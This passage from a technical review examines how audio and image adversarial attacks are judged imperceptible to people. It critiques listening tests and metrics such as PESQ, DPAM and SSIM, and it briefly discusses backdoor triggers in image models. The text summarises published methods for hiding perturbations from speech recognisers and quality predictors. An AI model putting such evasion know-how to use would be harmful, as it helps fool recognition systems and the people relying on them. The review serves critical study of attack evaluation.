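All the altered recordings in this part of the study were digital files, which fool the recogniser only if they reach it without passing through a loudspeaker and microphone. The comparison attack was Carlini and Wagner's 2018 method, which limits the L∞ norm of the perturbation.

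| Test | Unaltered recording | L∞ attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip: heard background noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Two clips: called them different | 15% | 76% | 24% |
| Two clips: picked the original | 50% by guessing | 82% | 66% |

Masking made the attack much harder to detect. When listeners heard a single clip, d′ was about 1.3 for the L∞ attack but only 0.14 for the masked one. When they compared the two attacks directly, they chose the masked version as more natural 83% of the time.

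The results don't fully support the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title, though. People who had the original for comparison picked it 66% of the time. If they guessed whenever they couldn't hear a difference, they heard one in about a third of the pairs. They also called 24% of masked pairs different, compared with 15% of pairs that were two copies of the same file.

In the single-clip test, the researchers found no significant difference between 23% and 19%, but as in the image studies, this doesn't prove equivalence. If participants and questions were split evenly, each percentage rests on about 170 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly −5 to 13 points. That range is consistent with either no added noticeability or a modest amount. Participants also improved with practice, by about 3% between the first and second halves of the test.

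Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, object to using crowdsourced listening tests as evidence that changes are imperceptible, because researchers control neither the participants' hearing nor their equipment. This matters most when participants heard nothing. Poor headphones or a noisy room could hide a faint hiss that someone with better equipment would catch, so the 23% may be too low for a careful listener. The objection is weaker when participants did hear the noise, since they heard it despite those conditions.

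### Masked examples built to survive a room

In a practical attack on a voice assistant, the sound usually has to travel through the air, where echoes change it before it reaches the microphone. When Qin and colleagues played their masked digital files in simulated rooms, none of them still fooled the recogniser.

To make the attack robust, they ran each recording through many randomly chosen simulated rooms while optimising the noise, which required larger perturbations. The attack's success rate in new simulated rooms fell from 63% to about 50% after they applied the masking penalty. They did not play these recordings through real loudspeakers.

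| Test | Unaltered recording | Robust attack | Robust and masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip: heard background noise | 6% | 100% | 83% |
| Two clips: picked the original | 50% by guessing | 97% | 89% |
| Two clips: called them different | not given | 95% | 71% |

With 83% hits and 6% false alarms, d′ is 0.95 − (−1.55), or about 2.5. Most people could therefore hear the noise easily, even without the original for comparison. Masking still helped, since listeners who compared the two robust versions found less distortion in the masked one 91% of the time.

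The false-alarm rate for clean recordings fell from 19% in the digital experiment to 6% in this one. Qin and colleagues think that hearing obviously noisy examples made the clean ones easier to recognise. So the false-alarm rate depended partly on which attacks were in the test. With the earlier rate of 19%, d′ would still have been high, at about 1.8.

The masking model may still have been accurate about what people hear. An attack that has to survive echoes may need more noise than the speech can hide, and the penalty allows the optimiser to exceed the masking threshold when it can't otherwise succeed. To tell whether this excess noise or an error in the model explains the result, researchers would need to compare the noise above the threshold in each recording with how often people heard it. Qin and colleagues report only the percentages for each kind of attack.

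### More noise but better ratings

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, repeated much of this comparison with a different recogniser. They applied masking and simulated echoes from the start instead of in a later stage. Their masking model also distinguishes tones from noise-like sounds, because the two hide other sounds to different degrees. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone.

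Twenty-five of the researchers' colleagues and friends completed an online survey, using their own headphones or speakers. For the quality ranking, they ordered the four attacks from best (1) to worst (4). The baseline in the table limits the L2 norm.

| Recording | Average SNR | Called clean | Called identical to the original | Average quality rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 82% | 90% | – |
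| Baseline attack | 22.7 dB | 14% | 0% | 2.58 |
| Robust attack | 15.6 dB | 2% | not tested | 3.68 |
| Masked attack | 7.1 dB | 36% | 44% | 1.18 |
| Robust and masked attack | 3.6 dB | 6% | 0% | 2.56 |

The masked attack's SNR was nearly 16 dB lower than the baseline's, which means about 37 times as much noise energy relative to the speech. Participants nevertheless called it clean more than twice as often and ranked it well ahead on quality. The robust and masked attack had even more noise, but tied with the baseline on quality. SNR would put the four attacks in a very different order. (The abstract describes the masked attacks as improving the SNR, but the paper's own results show the opposite.)

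The 2023 listeners were better at detecting masked attacks than those in the 2019 digital experiment. They said that 64% of the masked clips and 18% of the originals weren't clean, a d′ of about 1.3, compared with 0.14 in 2019. They were mostly young adults in quiet surroundings, and they were asked about unusual noise, artefacts and manipulations, not just background noise. The attacks also differed, and an SNR of 7 dB leaves a lot of noise to mask. So an attack designed around a masking threshold may be nearly inaudible in one study and easy to hear in another.

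But the two studies agree closely on the robust and masked attack. Participants in 2023 called 94% of these clips not clean, which gives a d′ of about 2.5, the same as in the earlier experiment.

When Ettenhofer and colleagues told participants that one of two clips was the original, they picked it correctly 80% of the time for both the baseline and the masked attack, so masking did not make the attack harder to detect in this test. The survey software displayed a small waveform for each clip, which may have helped people who couldn't hear a difference. Each percentage for a single type of clip comes from only two recordings, so one unusually noisy recording could have changed the results considerably.

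The robust attacks were also much less effective in reality than in simulation. When the researchers first played them through a loudspeaker in a small office, none produced the full target sentence. After they matched the simulated echoes to that room, only 8.4% did, so making the noise loud enough to hear had helped the attacker very little.

### MUSHRA and the Dompteur experiment

*DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) uses masking to defend a speech recogniser by discarding the parts of a recording that people aren't expected to hear, so an attacker can no longer hide noise there. The recogniser also ignores frequencies outside 200 to 7,000 Hz. A setting called Φ raises the hearing threshold by a chosen number of decibels, which removes more of the sound and forces the attacker to make the noise louder.

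They measured this noise by segmental SNR, which is calculated by splitting the recording into 16-millisecond segments, computing the SNR of each in decibels, and averaging the results. This gives quiet segments as much weight as loud ones. In the earlier example, if the noise continued through both the vowel and the pause, the ordinary SNR would be 29 dB, because the vowel supplies nearly all the energy. The segmental SNR would be only 9 dB, the average of 32 dB in the vowel and −14 dB in the pause. Segmental SNR still doesn't account for the frequency of the noise, and averaging can hide a short burst.

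Against an ordinary recogniser, masked attacks on speech had an average segmental SNR of 8.7 dB. Against Dompteur with Φ at 12 dB, the average was −15.6 dB, so the noise was much stronger than the speech. The researchers report this difference as 24.33 dB of extra noise, based on the two attacks out of 50 that succeeded.

To find out how the attacks sounded, the researchers ran a MUSHRA test (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), a standard method in which listeners rate several versions of the same recording from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent). The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original, called the hidden reference, and a deliberately degraded copy, called the anchor. A listener who can hear the differences should rate the reference highest and the anchor lowest.

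Each set in this study had six versions: the reference, the anchor, a masked attack on the ordinary recogniser, and attacks on Dompteur with Φ at 0, 6 and 12 dB. The anchor was the original with combined noise from the attacks added at a segmental SNR at least 6 dB below that of any attack in the set. The researchers recruited 355 people on Mechanical Turk, who rated two sets each of speech, music and birdsong. They excluded anyone who couldn't tell the anchor from the reference.

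The version a person heard, out of six, explained 76.5% of the variance in the ratings. The researchers take this as strong evidence that Dompteur forces attackers to make audible changes. But much of the explained variance could come from the reference and the anchor, which are meant to lie at opposite ends of the scale. Suppose the reference averaged 95, the anchor 5 and all four attacks exactly 50, with a standard deviation of 15 within each version. The version would then explain 75% of the variance, even though listeners rated all four attacks the same on average. The average ratings for each attack are therefore better evidence than the overall percentage.

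Eisenhofer and colleagues also report that the ratings correlate with segmental SNR, but they don't give the correlation coefficient in their main account. Their statistical models explain 82% of the variance in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. These figures don't show how well segmental SNR predicts ratings, because the models predict them from the version that people heard, not from its SNR.

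MUSHRA also doesn't locate the point at which people start to hear a change. Vadillo and Santana note that it is mainly for intermediate levels of quality and that other tests exist for small impairments. This matters little for Dompteur, whose designers wanted to show that the noise was plainly audible. It matters more for attacks that are supposed to go unheard. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) present one that also uses hearing thresholds in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. They describe the altered recordings as "barely distinguishable" from the originals, but according to Vadillo and Santana's summary, the altered recordings scored considerably lower in their MUSHRA test.

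Segmental SNR is also hard to compare across types of sound. With Φ at 12 dB, successful attacks averaged −15.6 dB for speech, −12.3 dB for birdsong and 1.9 dB for music. Eisenhofer and colleagues found all three similarly distorted, although these figures suggest the music should sound far cleaner. They explain that the energy in music varies over a wider range, which makes the added noise count for less in the calculation. A limit chosen on speech could therefore let through music with obvious noise. Vadillo, in the University of the Basque Country's *how to fool audio models for ai*, similarly expects different kinds of audio to need different metrics.

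## Speech-quality scores and models trained on listeners' ratings

Decibel measures describe the noise that an attacker adds. PESQ instead predicts how people would rate the altered recording.

### How PESQ works

In 2001, the International Telecommunication Union standardised PESQ, a program that compares a recording with its original, for testing telephone networks. It introduced a successor, POLQA, in 2011, but de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, note that researchers still commonly use PESQ.

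1. Bring both recordings to the same overall level and line them up in time, since a phone network can change the volume and add delays.
2. Pass both through a hearing model. It measures the energy in short stretches of sound, in frequency bands spaced roughly as the ear separates them, and converts the energy to perceived loudness.
3. Subtract one loudness pattern from the other. Differences that are small compared with the sound around them count as zero, which is a crude form of masking.
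4. Average the remaining differences over the recording, giving extra weight to the worst moments. This produces a disturbance D. A second average, A, counts added sound more heavily than missing sound, because listeners tend to mind it more.
5. Combine the two: score = 4.5 − 0.1 × D − 0.0309 × A.

The designers fitted this formula to ratings from listening tests, and later versions convert the result to the MOS scale of 1 to 5.

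PESQ predicts how people would rate a recording's quality, not how likely they are to notice a change. In the usual rating test for telephone speech, people grade one recording at a time without comparing it with the original. PESQ's alignment step also removes some differences that people would hear. For example, a copy at half the volume should get a nearly perfect score, though anyone comparing it with the original would notice the difference at once. PESQ can also penalise changes that people can't hear.

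### STOI and intelligibility

STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) predicts how well people will understand the words in a recording. For each frequency band, it correlates the rise and fall of the sound in the altered recording with that in the original, over stretches of about 0.4 seconds. De Oliveira and colleagues caution that ESTOI, a later version, should give scores that rise with intelligibility, but not linearly or in the same way on every dataset.

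Speech can be easy to understand and still sound bad. In a noise-removal test in *CDPAM* (Manocha, Jin and colleagues, 2021), listeners rated noisy recordings 2.61 out of 5 on average and the best cleaned versions 4.07. The STOI scores for the same two sets were 91.5 and 94.9 out of 100. A high STOI score, like a correct answer in the word-recognition tests on attacked speech, therefore doesn't show that listeners didn't notice the noise.

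### A listening test of attacks on UTMOS

The most direct comparison of PESQ with listeners' ratings of adversarial speech comes from an attack on UTMOS, a neural network that predicts ratings without using the original recording. UTMOS won a 2022 competition for such predictors, where its average scores for each speech-generating system had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with people's ratings.

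Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, altered clean recordings with two attacks. The score-preserving attack makes a recording sound worse while keeping its UTMOS score high. The quality-preserving attack lowers the score while trying to preserve how good the recording sounds. They ran each attack by changing the audio samples directly, by changing a spectrogram that the HiFi-GAN network turns back into sound, and by changing the compressed code of EnCodec, a neural audio codec. To limit the damage, the quality-preserving attack penalised the L2 distance between the altered samples, spectrogram or code and their starting point. Huang and Toda computed PESQ only after the optimisation.

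Fourteen people then each rated 80 recordings on a five-point scale. The recordings came in eight groups of ten, six of which contained attacks meant to preserve quality. The table lists two groups for each form of the attack, with different weights on the penalty.

| Group | UTMOS | PESQ | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.50 | 4.46 |
| Random noise | 2.51 | 1.32 | 2.01 |
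| Samples, gentler | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| Samples, stronger | 1.50 | 2.35 | 2.69 |
| Spectrogram, gentler | 2.16 | 2.34 | 2.24 |
| Spectrogram, stronger | 1.35 | 2.19 | 1.96 |
| EnCodec, gentler | 2.01 | 3.41 | 3.50 |
| EnCodec, stronger | 1.36 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

PESQ's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.90 over single recordings and 0.96 over the eight group averages. With only eight points, the second figure has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.79 to 0.99. The correlation is still about 0.96 over the six attacked groups in the table, without the two easy cases (the originals and the random noise).

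Every attack lowered listeners' quality ratings. Even the least damaging attack averaged 3.61, compared with 4.46 for the originals, and every attacked group's ratings differed significantly from the originals' (p < 10⁻¹⁴). Listeners evidently heard something wrong, although nobody asked them whether two recordings were the same.

The table also has no group with an average PESQ between 3.58 and 4.50, where a claim of imperceptibility would need data. The test therefore can't show whether listeners would notice a change that scores 4.2. Listeners gave the unaltered recordings an average rating of 4.46 out of 5, which is another reason not to read a rating slightly below the maximum as a sign that people heard an attack.

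The score-preserving attack was much more effective against UTMOS, producing recordings with low PESQ scores but UTMOS scores close to those of clean speech. When Huang and Toda changed the samples directly, the first step buried the speech in strong white noise and the UTMOS score collapsed. Further small adjustments to the noise brought the score back up. They didn't play these recordings to the listeners, because both PESQ and their own listening indicated severe damage. High UTMOS scores for such damaged speech would undermine a claim of imperceptibility based on UTMOS.

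### A quality-preserving attack that listeners mostly missed

Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) had more success at lowering a predicted rating without audible damage. In *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*, they attacked DNSMOS, another network that rates speech without the original recording. In one example, adding noise at a relative level of −36 dB cut its three scores from about 4 to about 1.

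Thirty-five people listened to 30 pairs of recordings, as often as they liked, and said whether the recordings in each pair differed. An attack had altered one recording in 21 of the pairs, and the recordings in the other nine were identical. No more than 10 listeners reported a difference in any pair. Two pairs reached 10, and in one of them the recordings were identical. This is fairly good evidence that the changes were hard to hear.

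The paper's statistical test adds little. Lin and colleagues found that each person judged between 8 and 17 of the 30 pairs correctly, and concluded that people were probably guessing, since guessing gives 15 on average. But most of the pairs were altered and most of the answers were "identical", so a cautious listener would score badly even with some ability to hear the noise. For example, someone who calls 25% of the altered pairs and 5% of the identical ones different would get about 14 right. By the rough yes-or-no formula, that person has a d′ of about 1. Separate hit and false-alarm rates would have shown whether people could hear the noise.

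### Training speech systems to raise PESQ

PESQ did well in the UTMOS test, but the attacks there weren't designed to raise it. Engineers who build speech enhancement systems, which remove noise from recordings, often train them to raise PESQ. They include it in the training loss, using either a differentiable version of PESQ or a second network that learns to predict it.

Some of the 2026 study's researchers also trained an extreme case, the PESQetarian, with a loss focused on PESQ. De Oliveira and colleagues recount that it earned high PESQ scores but did very poorly in a listening test. In practice, systems combine PESQ with other losses, so the 2026 study tested that milder use.

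Twelve audio experts compared pairs of recordings in a soundproof booth, choosing the one that sounded better in each pair. Each expert judged 56 pairs, including eight checks. The table shows three versions of the enhancement system SB-SGMSE+, trained with different weights on PESQ. The familiar recordings came from the same collection as the training data, and the unfamiliar ones from a harder collection.

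| Weight on PESQ | PESQ, familiar recordings | PESQ, unfamiliar recordings | Strength in listeners' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 1.85 | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 2.26 | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 | 2.32 | 0.095 |

PESQ ranks the three versions in the opposite order to the listeners. The strengths in the last column come from a Bradley-Terry model, in which one version's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The version with no PESQ in its loss would beat the version with the most PESQ in about 85% of comparisons and the medium version in about 59%.

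Using less PESQ in training did less harm. On familiar recordings, listeners liked the version with a medium amount almost as much as the one without PESQ. In another system, SEMamba, adding a PESQ term raised the score on familiar recordings only from 3.35 to 3.42 and lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 2.21 to 2.16. Overall, listeners preferred the version without the term (p = 0.03).

### DPAM and just noticeable differences

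PESQ and UTMOS predict quality ratings, whereas DPAM (deep perceptual audio metric) is a network trained on people's reports of whether they noticed a difference. In *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) collected these reports by playing people a reference recording and an altered one, and asking whether the two were exactly the same or different.

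The alterations included background noise, echo, MP3 compression, pops and dropouts. After each answer, a program estimated the strength at which that listener would say "different" half the time and used it for the next pair, because testing every strength would have wasted most of the answers on pairs that are obviously the same or obviously different. Workers on Mechanical Turk gave about 55,000 usable answers, split almost evenly between "same" and "different".

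To compute the distance, DPAM feeds both recordings through the network and compares the activations at each layer, much as LPIPS does for images:

D = Σₗ (1 / TₗCₗ) Σ |wₗ ⊙ (Fₗ − F′ₗ)|,

where Fₗ and F′ₗ are the activations at layer l, Tₗ is the number of time steps, Cₗ is the number of channels and wₗ holds the learned weights. Unlike LPIPS, it adds up absolute differences and doesn't rescale the activations. In the version that worked best overall, the researchers also trained the whole network on the listeners' answers instead of starting from one trained to classify sounds.

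A small extra network turns D into p, the predicted chance that the listener says "different". With h = 1 for the answer "different" and h = 0 for "same", the training loss is the cross-entropy

loss = −h × log(p) − (1 − h) × log(1 − p).

If a listener says "different", the loss is about 0.1 when the network gave that answer a 90% chance and about 2.3 when it gave it a 10% chance.

Of the audio metrics here, DPAM's p comes closest to a probability of detection, but it has two weaknesses as evidence that a change is imperceptible. The listening tests gathered answers around the point where listeners report "different" half the time, while an imperceptible change is one that hardly anybody reports. The tests also used obvious distortions as check questions instead of identical pairs, so they didn't measure how often listeners report a difference when there is none.

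### Small and large differences

Manocha and colleagues tested DPAM on recordings and ratings from other researchers' studies, with voices, listeners and kinds of damage that weren't in its training data. It did well where the differences were subtle. For example, on speech from software that restores missing high frequencies, DPAM had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with listeners' ratings, compared with 0.21 for PESQ.

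DPAM did worse on larger differences. The 2021 paper by Manocha and colleagues reports that DPAM's correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.45 for software that removes echoes, where PESQ reached 0.85, and 0.10 for an older collection of denoised speech, where PESQ reached 0.68. According to the paper, DPAM also may not work well for unfamiliar speakers.

CDPAM, the version introduced in that paper, was meant to fix this. The researchers first trained a network, without human answers, to separate what a recording contains from how it sounds. They then trained it on the DPAM answers, and finally on about 30,000 new judgements of which of two recordings was closer to a reference. The table shows how often each metric picked the same recording as the listeners in tests of this kind.

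| Metric | Subtle high-frequency differences | Simulated noise, echo and compression |
|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 38.1% | 86.1% |
| DPAM | 87.7% | 71.8% |
| CDPAM | 75.9% | 87.7% |

PESQ did worse than guessing on the subtle differences. CDPAM did better than DPAM on larger differences but worse on subtle ones. The last stage of CDPAM's training seems to be partly responsible. It lowered the correlation with ratings of the high-frequency restoration software from 0.79 to 0.65, but raised the correlations on two collections with larger differences. CDPAM is therefore the better general measure of similarity, but it isn't clearly better for judging whether people notice a faint change.

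Both metrics have also served as training losses. Listeners preferred the output of a denoising network when it was trained with DPAM rather than other losses. Adding CDPAM to the training of another denoiser raised its average rating from 3.73 to 3.86, and fine-tuning with CDPAM raised it to 4.07, although the version rated 3.86 had the best PESQ score. These results are better than those for systems trained on PESQ, but they show only that DPAM and CDPAM can guide a network towards cleaner speech. Neither paper includes a search, like an attacker's, for audible changes that leave the distance close to zero.

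### qDev, SRS and the Parrot-Trained study

*Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) compared several metrics with listeners' scores before choosing one for an attack on speaker recognition, which identifies people by voice. The attack needs only a few seconds of the target's speech. It generates more speech in the same voice, trains a local copy of a recogniser on it, and looks for changes that fool the copy and may also fool the real system.

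One candidate was qDev, which the same five researchers and a colleague had built in 2022 for *Perception-Aware Attack*, a paper on adversarial music. They fitted a regression that predicts people's judgements of altered music from features of the audio. They then searched for changes that fooled the software while keeping the predicted difference small. *MAIA* (2025), a paper on attacking music software, suggests that the method's reliance on subjective evaluations could limit how far it generalises.

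Duan and colleagues didn't test qDev directly on speech because it had been trained on music. They used the same procedure to train a new model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), on their speech samples. They called its output the speech-regression score (SRS).

The listening study used 90 altered speech samples. Thirty had added noise, thirty had "twisted" features (a different pitch or speed), and thirty had environmental sounds in the background, such as wind, engines or music. Thirty college students compared each sample with its original on a scale from 1 to 7.

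The table gives Spearman correlations with their scores. For L2 and L∞, a good result is close to −1. The signal-to-carrier ratio is another name for the SNR, where "carrier" means the sound the attacker adds. The harmonics-to-noise ratio measures how much of a voice is regular vibration, and NISQA is a neural network that predicts speech quality.

| Metric | Needs the original? | Noise | Environmental sounds | Pitch and speed | All 90 |
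|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRS | Yes | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| L2 | Yes | −0.93 | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| L∞ | Yes | −0.92 | −0.48 | −0.01 | −0.46 |
| Signal-to-carrier ratio | Yes | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | No | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| NISQA | No | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

As with images, the norms ranked amounts of noise well but failed on other kinds of change. NISQA showed the same pattern. Its correlation was weakest for changes to pitch and rhythm, which an earlier attack, Smack, had used it to control. The two metrics that need no original had lower correlations over all 90 samples than for any single kind of change.

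The signal-to-carrier ratio's 0.40 on noise is hard to reconcile with L2's −0.93. For a recording of a given loudness, the two measures give the same information. They could rank the noisy samples so differently only if the original recordings varied enormously in loudness, so the published figures may contain an error.

SRS has the best overall result, but the comparison favours it. Duan and colleagues used ratings from this study both to train SRS and to compute the correlations, and their main account mentions no held-out test samples. If there were none, the forest could match the ratings closely even with features of little predictive value, because each tree in a random forest is typically trained on a random draw that includes about 63% of the samples, so most trees would have been trained on the rating they were predicting. The correlation of 0.92 is therefore weak evidence of how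 well SRS would predict ratings of new speech.

The scale also concerns the voice more than the whole recording. A score of 7 meant that the speakers in the two clips sounded very similar. A listener could give a 7 to a clip with a loud engine behind an unchanged voice, which may help explain why environmental sounds scored best. Voice similarity may be a reasonable measure for an attacker who wants the sound to pass as ordinary background noise, but it doesn't show that listeners missed the change.

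### SRS inside an attack

Duan and colleagues then used SRS in the objective of their attack, which mixes pitch-shifted environmental sounds into the speech and adjusts the loudness of each. The published formula adds SRS to a quantity that the attack minimises. Taken literally, this would reward bad ratings, so the sign is probably a mistake.

Another 45 students, who hadn't taken part before, rated the results of three attacks. The table shows the cases where the original speaker and the target were the same gender. The SRS column comes from recordings played to smart speakers, such as an Amazon Echo.

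| Attack | Average SRS | Listeners' average |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 4.77 | 5.39 |
| Smack | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| QFA2SR | 2.75 | 3.62 |

This is better evidence for SRS than the correlations are, because the listeners and the attacks were new. SRS ranked the three attacks correctly. It also underrated the attack optimised against it. If that attack had exploited errors in SRS, SRS would have overrated it.

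The optimiser had few ways to find such errors, though, because it could only set the levels of 50 pre-selected sounds. An attack that changes every audio sample can adjust tens of thousands of values per second of speech, and SRS might do much worse against it. The three averages also don't show how SRS performs on single recordings.

### A 2025 study of altered music

Liu, Sang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025). They made 18,000 altered versions of ten-second clips from 1,000 pieces of music by adding three kinds of noise, shifting the pitch, changing the speed or compressing the dynamic range (the gap between loud and quiet). These changes imitate types of attack, but the researchers didn't optimise any of them to fool a model.

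The 200 volunteers, 50 of whom had a musical background, used their own headphones. At least five of them rated each pair from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). In a separate task, volunteers heard an original and two of its six altered versions, and chose the version that sounded more like the original. Every pair of versions came up once, for 45,000 choices in total. A version's score was the number of times volunteers chose it.

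Every existing metric correlated poorly with the ratings, with Spearman coefficients from 0.18 for SNR to 0.35 for the best. The metrics matched the forced choices slightly better.

| Metric | What it compares the clip with | Correlation with forced choices |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | The original | 0.26 |
| Log-spectral distance | The original | 0.32 |
| PEMO-Q (a hearing model) | The original | 0.31 |
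| CDPAM | The original | 0.22 |
| NOMAD | Any clean speech | 0.21 |
| SESQA | Nothing | 0.27 |
| Fréchet audio distance | The statistics of other audio | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| PAMT (the researchers' own) | The original | 0.65 |

The Fréchet audio distance is the audio counterpart of the Fréchet distance for images, and its result depended on which network supplied the activations. MERT, which was trained on music, worked best. CDPAM, NOMAD and SESQA were designed for speech. CDPAM did worse here than SNR, so its good results on unfamiliar speech didn't carry over to unfamiliar music and unfamiliar kinds of change.

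The forced choices are a doubtful measure of whether people notice the changes. Each set of six versions produces 15 choices, so the scores for every original add up to 15, however faint or obvious the changes are. Even if nobody could hear the changes in any of the six, some versions would still score higher than others. A version with a score of 4 may be badly distorted in one set and indistinguishable from the original in another. When the researchers pool all the songs, this limits how well even a perfect measure of audible difference could correlate with the scores.

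### How PAMT learned from its training data

PAMT passes MERT's activations through a smaller network trained to place each clip close to its altered version and to keep different clips apart. Liu and colleagues left the listeners' scores out of the training loss, using them only to decide when to stop training and to test the result.

The paper describes the training changes as imperceptible, but they include pitch shifts of up to five semitones and speed changes of up to 20%, which most people would hear easily. A network that learns to place the original and altered recordings close together learns to ignore audible differences.

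During training, PAMT also receives the type and strength of each change as an input. These labels aren't available for a real attack, and the researchers don't explain what PAMT receives instead. If they also supplied the true values during testing, PAMT had information that the other metrics lacked, and its 0.65 would overstate its performance on unknown attacks.

The test set held 20% of the data, but the paper doesn't say whether the researchers separated it by song or by listener. Each song has 18 altered versions on average, so if the split was random, a typical test pair shared its song with about 14 training pairs. Both sets contained the same six kinds of change, so the test didn't measure agreement with listeners on any kind absent from training.

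Liu and colleagues also used PAMT as the distance limit in adversarial training. A genre classifier trained this way had a worst-case accuracy of 46.5% against a group of attacks, compared with 33.0% after training with an Lp limit. The classifier received only PAMT's output, so the limit applied to the same numbers the classifier used. As with the LPIPS limit for images, the gain is weak evidence about what people notice. The researchers played none of the optimised recordings to listeners.

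## How attack papers turn scores into claims of imperceptibility

Without testing their attack on viewers or listeners, researchers can compute a score, compare it with a cut-off from someone else's study and report that people won't notice the attack. That study may have used different pictures, a different kind of distortion or a different version of the metric.

### A 4% loss of SSIM

*Adversarial Embedding* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2019) uses adversarial attacks to hide messages in pictures. Each altered picture makes a classifier give a chosen label, and the sequence of labels spells out the message. The method is only useful if people don't notice the changes. To check this, the researchers computed SSIM and LPIPS instead of asking viewers. They cite the JPEG pilot by Flynn and colleagues for their claim that people cannot perceive a change that lowers SSIM by less than 4%, and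 may start to notice between 4% and 8%.

The two percentages match the pilot's thresholds of 0.96 and 0.92, at which up to half of the participants could still report a difference. The table shows how many did, calculated from the published shares of "identical" answers.

| Photograph | SSIM 0.92 | SSIM 0.96 | SSIM 0.98 | SSIM 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 62% | 37% | 17% | 17% |
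| Landscape | 39% | 14% | 36% | 7% |
| Eagle | 88% | 50% | 23% | 8% |
| Cracked sewage | 67% | 46% | 25% | 21% |
| Apple | 42% | 21% | 4% | 8% |
| Windmill | 86% | 46% | 18% | 4% |

At the supposedly invisible level of 0.96, an average of 36% of participants reported a difference, even though the instructions were to answer "identical" if unsure. Single entries are noisy; the landscape's, for example, jumped from 14% to 36%.

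Some of these answers must be false alarms. Participants compared every original with itself ten times, so the pilot could have measured how many. Flynn and colleagues used those comparisons only to remove people who called identical pairs different more than half the time, and they don't publish the false-alarm rate. The answers at 0.999 suggest a rough upper limit of 11% for that rate. With a 36% hit rate, d′ is then about 0.9 or more by the yes-or-no formula, so participants could detect the compression to some extent.

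The pictures were also very different. The pilot used greyscale photographs up to 384 pixels across, damaged by JPEG compression, and its designers left colour for future work. Ghamizi and colleagues applied the figure to colour thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels with noise added by the PGD attack. Neither paper gives SSIM's window size or its treatment of colour.

The attack fails even the borrowed cut-off, with an average SSIM loss of 8.98% for one message and 6.02% for another. Ghamizi and colleagues concede in their results that some people could see minor effects, but they write in their abstract that the experiments confirm that humans don't notice the changes.

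They also compared their pictures with copies compressed as JPEGs at 75% quality. For the first message, LPIPS was 0.29% for the attack and 1.07% for JPEG, and they describe the attack as three times less noticeable. That holds only if noticeability rises in proportion to LPIPS, which nobody had shown. Taking the square root of both distances, as some versions of LPIPS do, would cut the ratio from 3.7 to 1.9 without changing either picture. SSIM doesn't support the claim either, because by that measure the attack did slightly more damage than JPEG for the first message and slightly less for the second.

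### An LPIPS distance of 0.5

Ghazanfari and colleagues took their LPIPS cut-off of 0.5 from Laidlaw and colleagues, who used it as the middle of three limits on the PPGD and LPA attacks. It was not a measured threshold for when people start to notice changes, and it applied to the unweighted variant of LPIPS.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) shows how much damage this cut-off could let through and how badly it can disagree with the one for SSIM. The paper introduces 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, and reports the mean and standard deviation of both scores at three L∞ limits. The last two columns of the table estimate how many images would pass each borrowed cut-off if the scores were normally distributed.

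| L∞ limit | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM | LPIPS below 0.5 | SSIM above 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 0.09 | 0.85 | nearly all | about 6% |
| 16 levels | 0.24 | 0.63 | about 98% | under 1% |
| 32 levels | 0.40 | 0.47 | about 73% | almost none |

The estimates are rough, because both scores have a fixed end point and are probably skewed. Still, most pictures whose colour values changed by up to 32 levels would pass the LPIPS cut-off, while most of those limited to 8 levels would fail the SSIM cut-off. Viewers in the preprint by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed many of the changes even at 8 levels, so the LPIPS cut-off is evidently far too loose here.

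Some papers make the opposite claim, that people can see a difference, which also needs evidence. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later switches on with a pattern called a trigger. The paper reports finding other patterns that switch on the same behaviour and calls them "perceptually distinct" from the original trigger, but its main text reports no test with human viewers.

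The new patterns could change each colour value by up to 32 levels, in pictures 32 or 64 pixels wide, so people would probably see them next to a clean picture. That doesn't show that people could tell one trigger from the other. A large LPIPS distance between the two wouldn't show it either, since attacks can produce large distances with faint changes. The security argument holds without the word "perceptually", because a defence that removes one trigger can miss another whether or not the two look different to people.

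### High SSIM and high LPIPS for the same pictures

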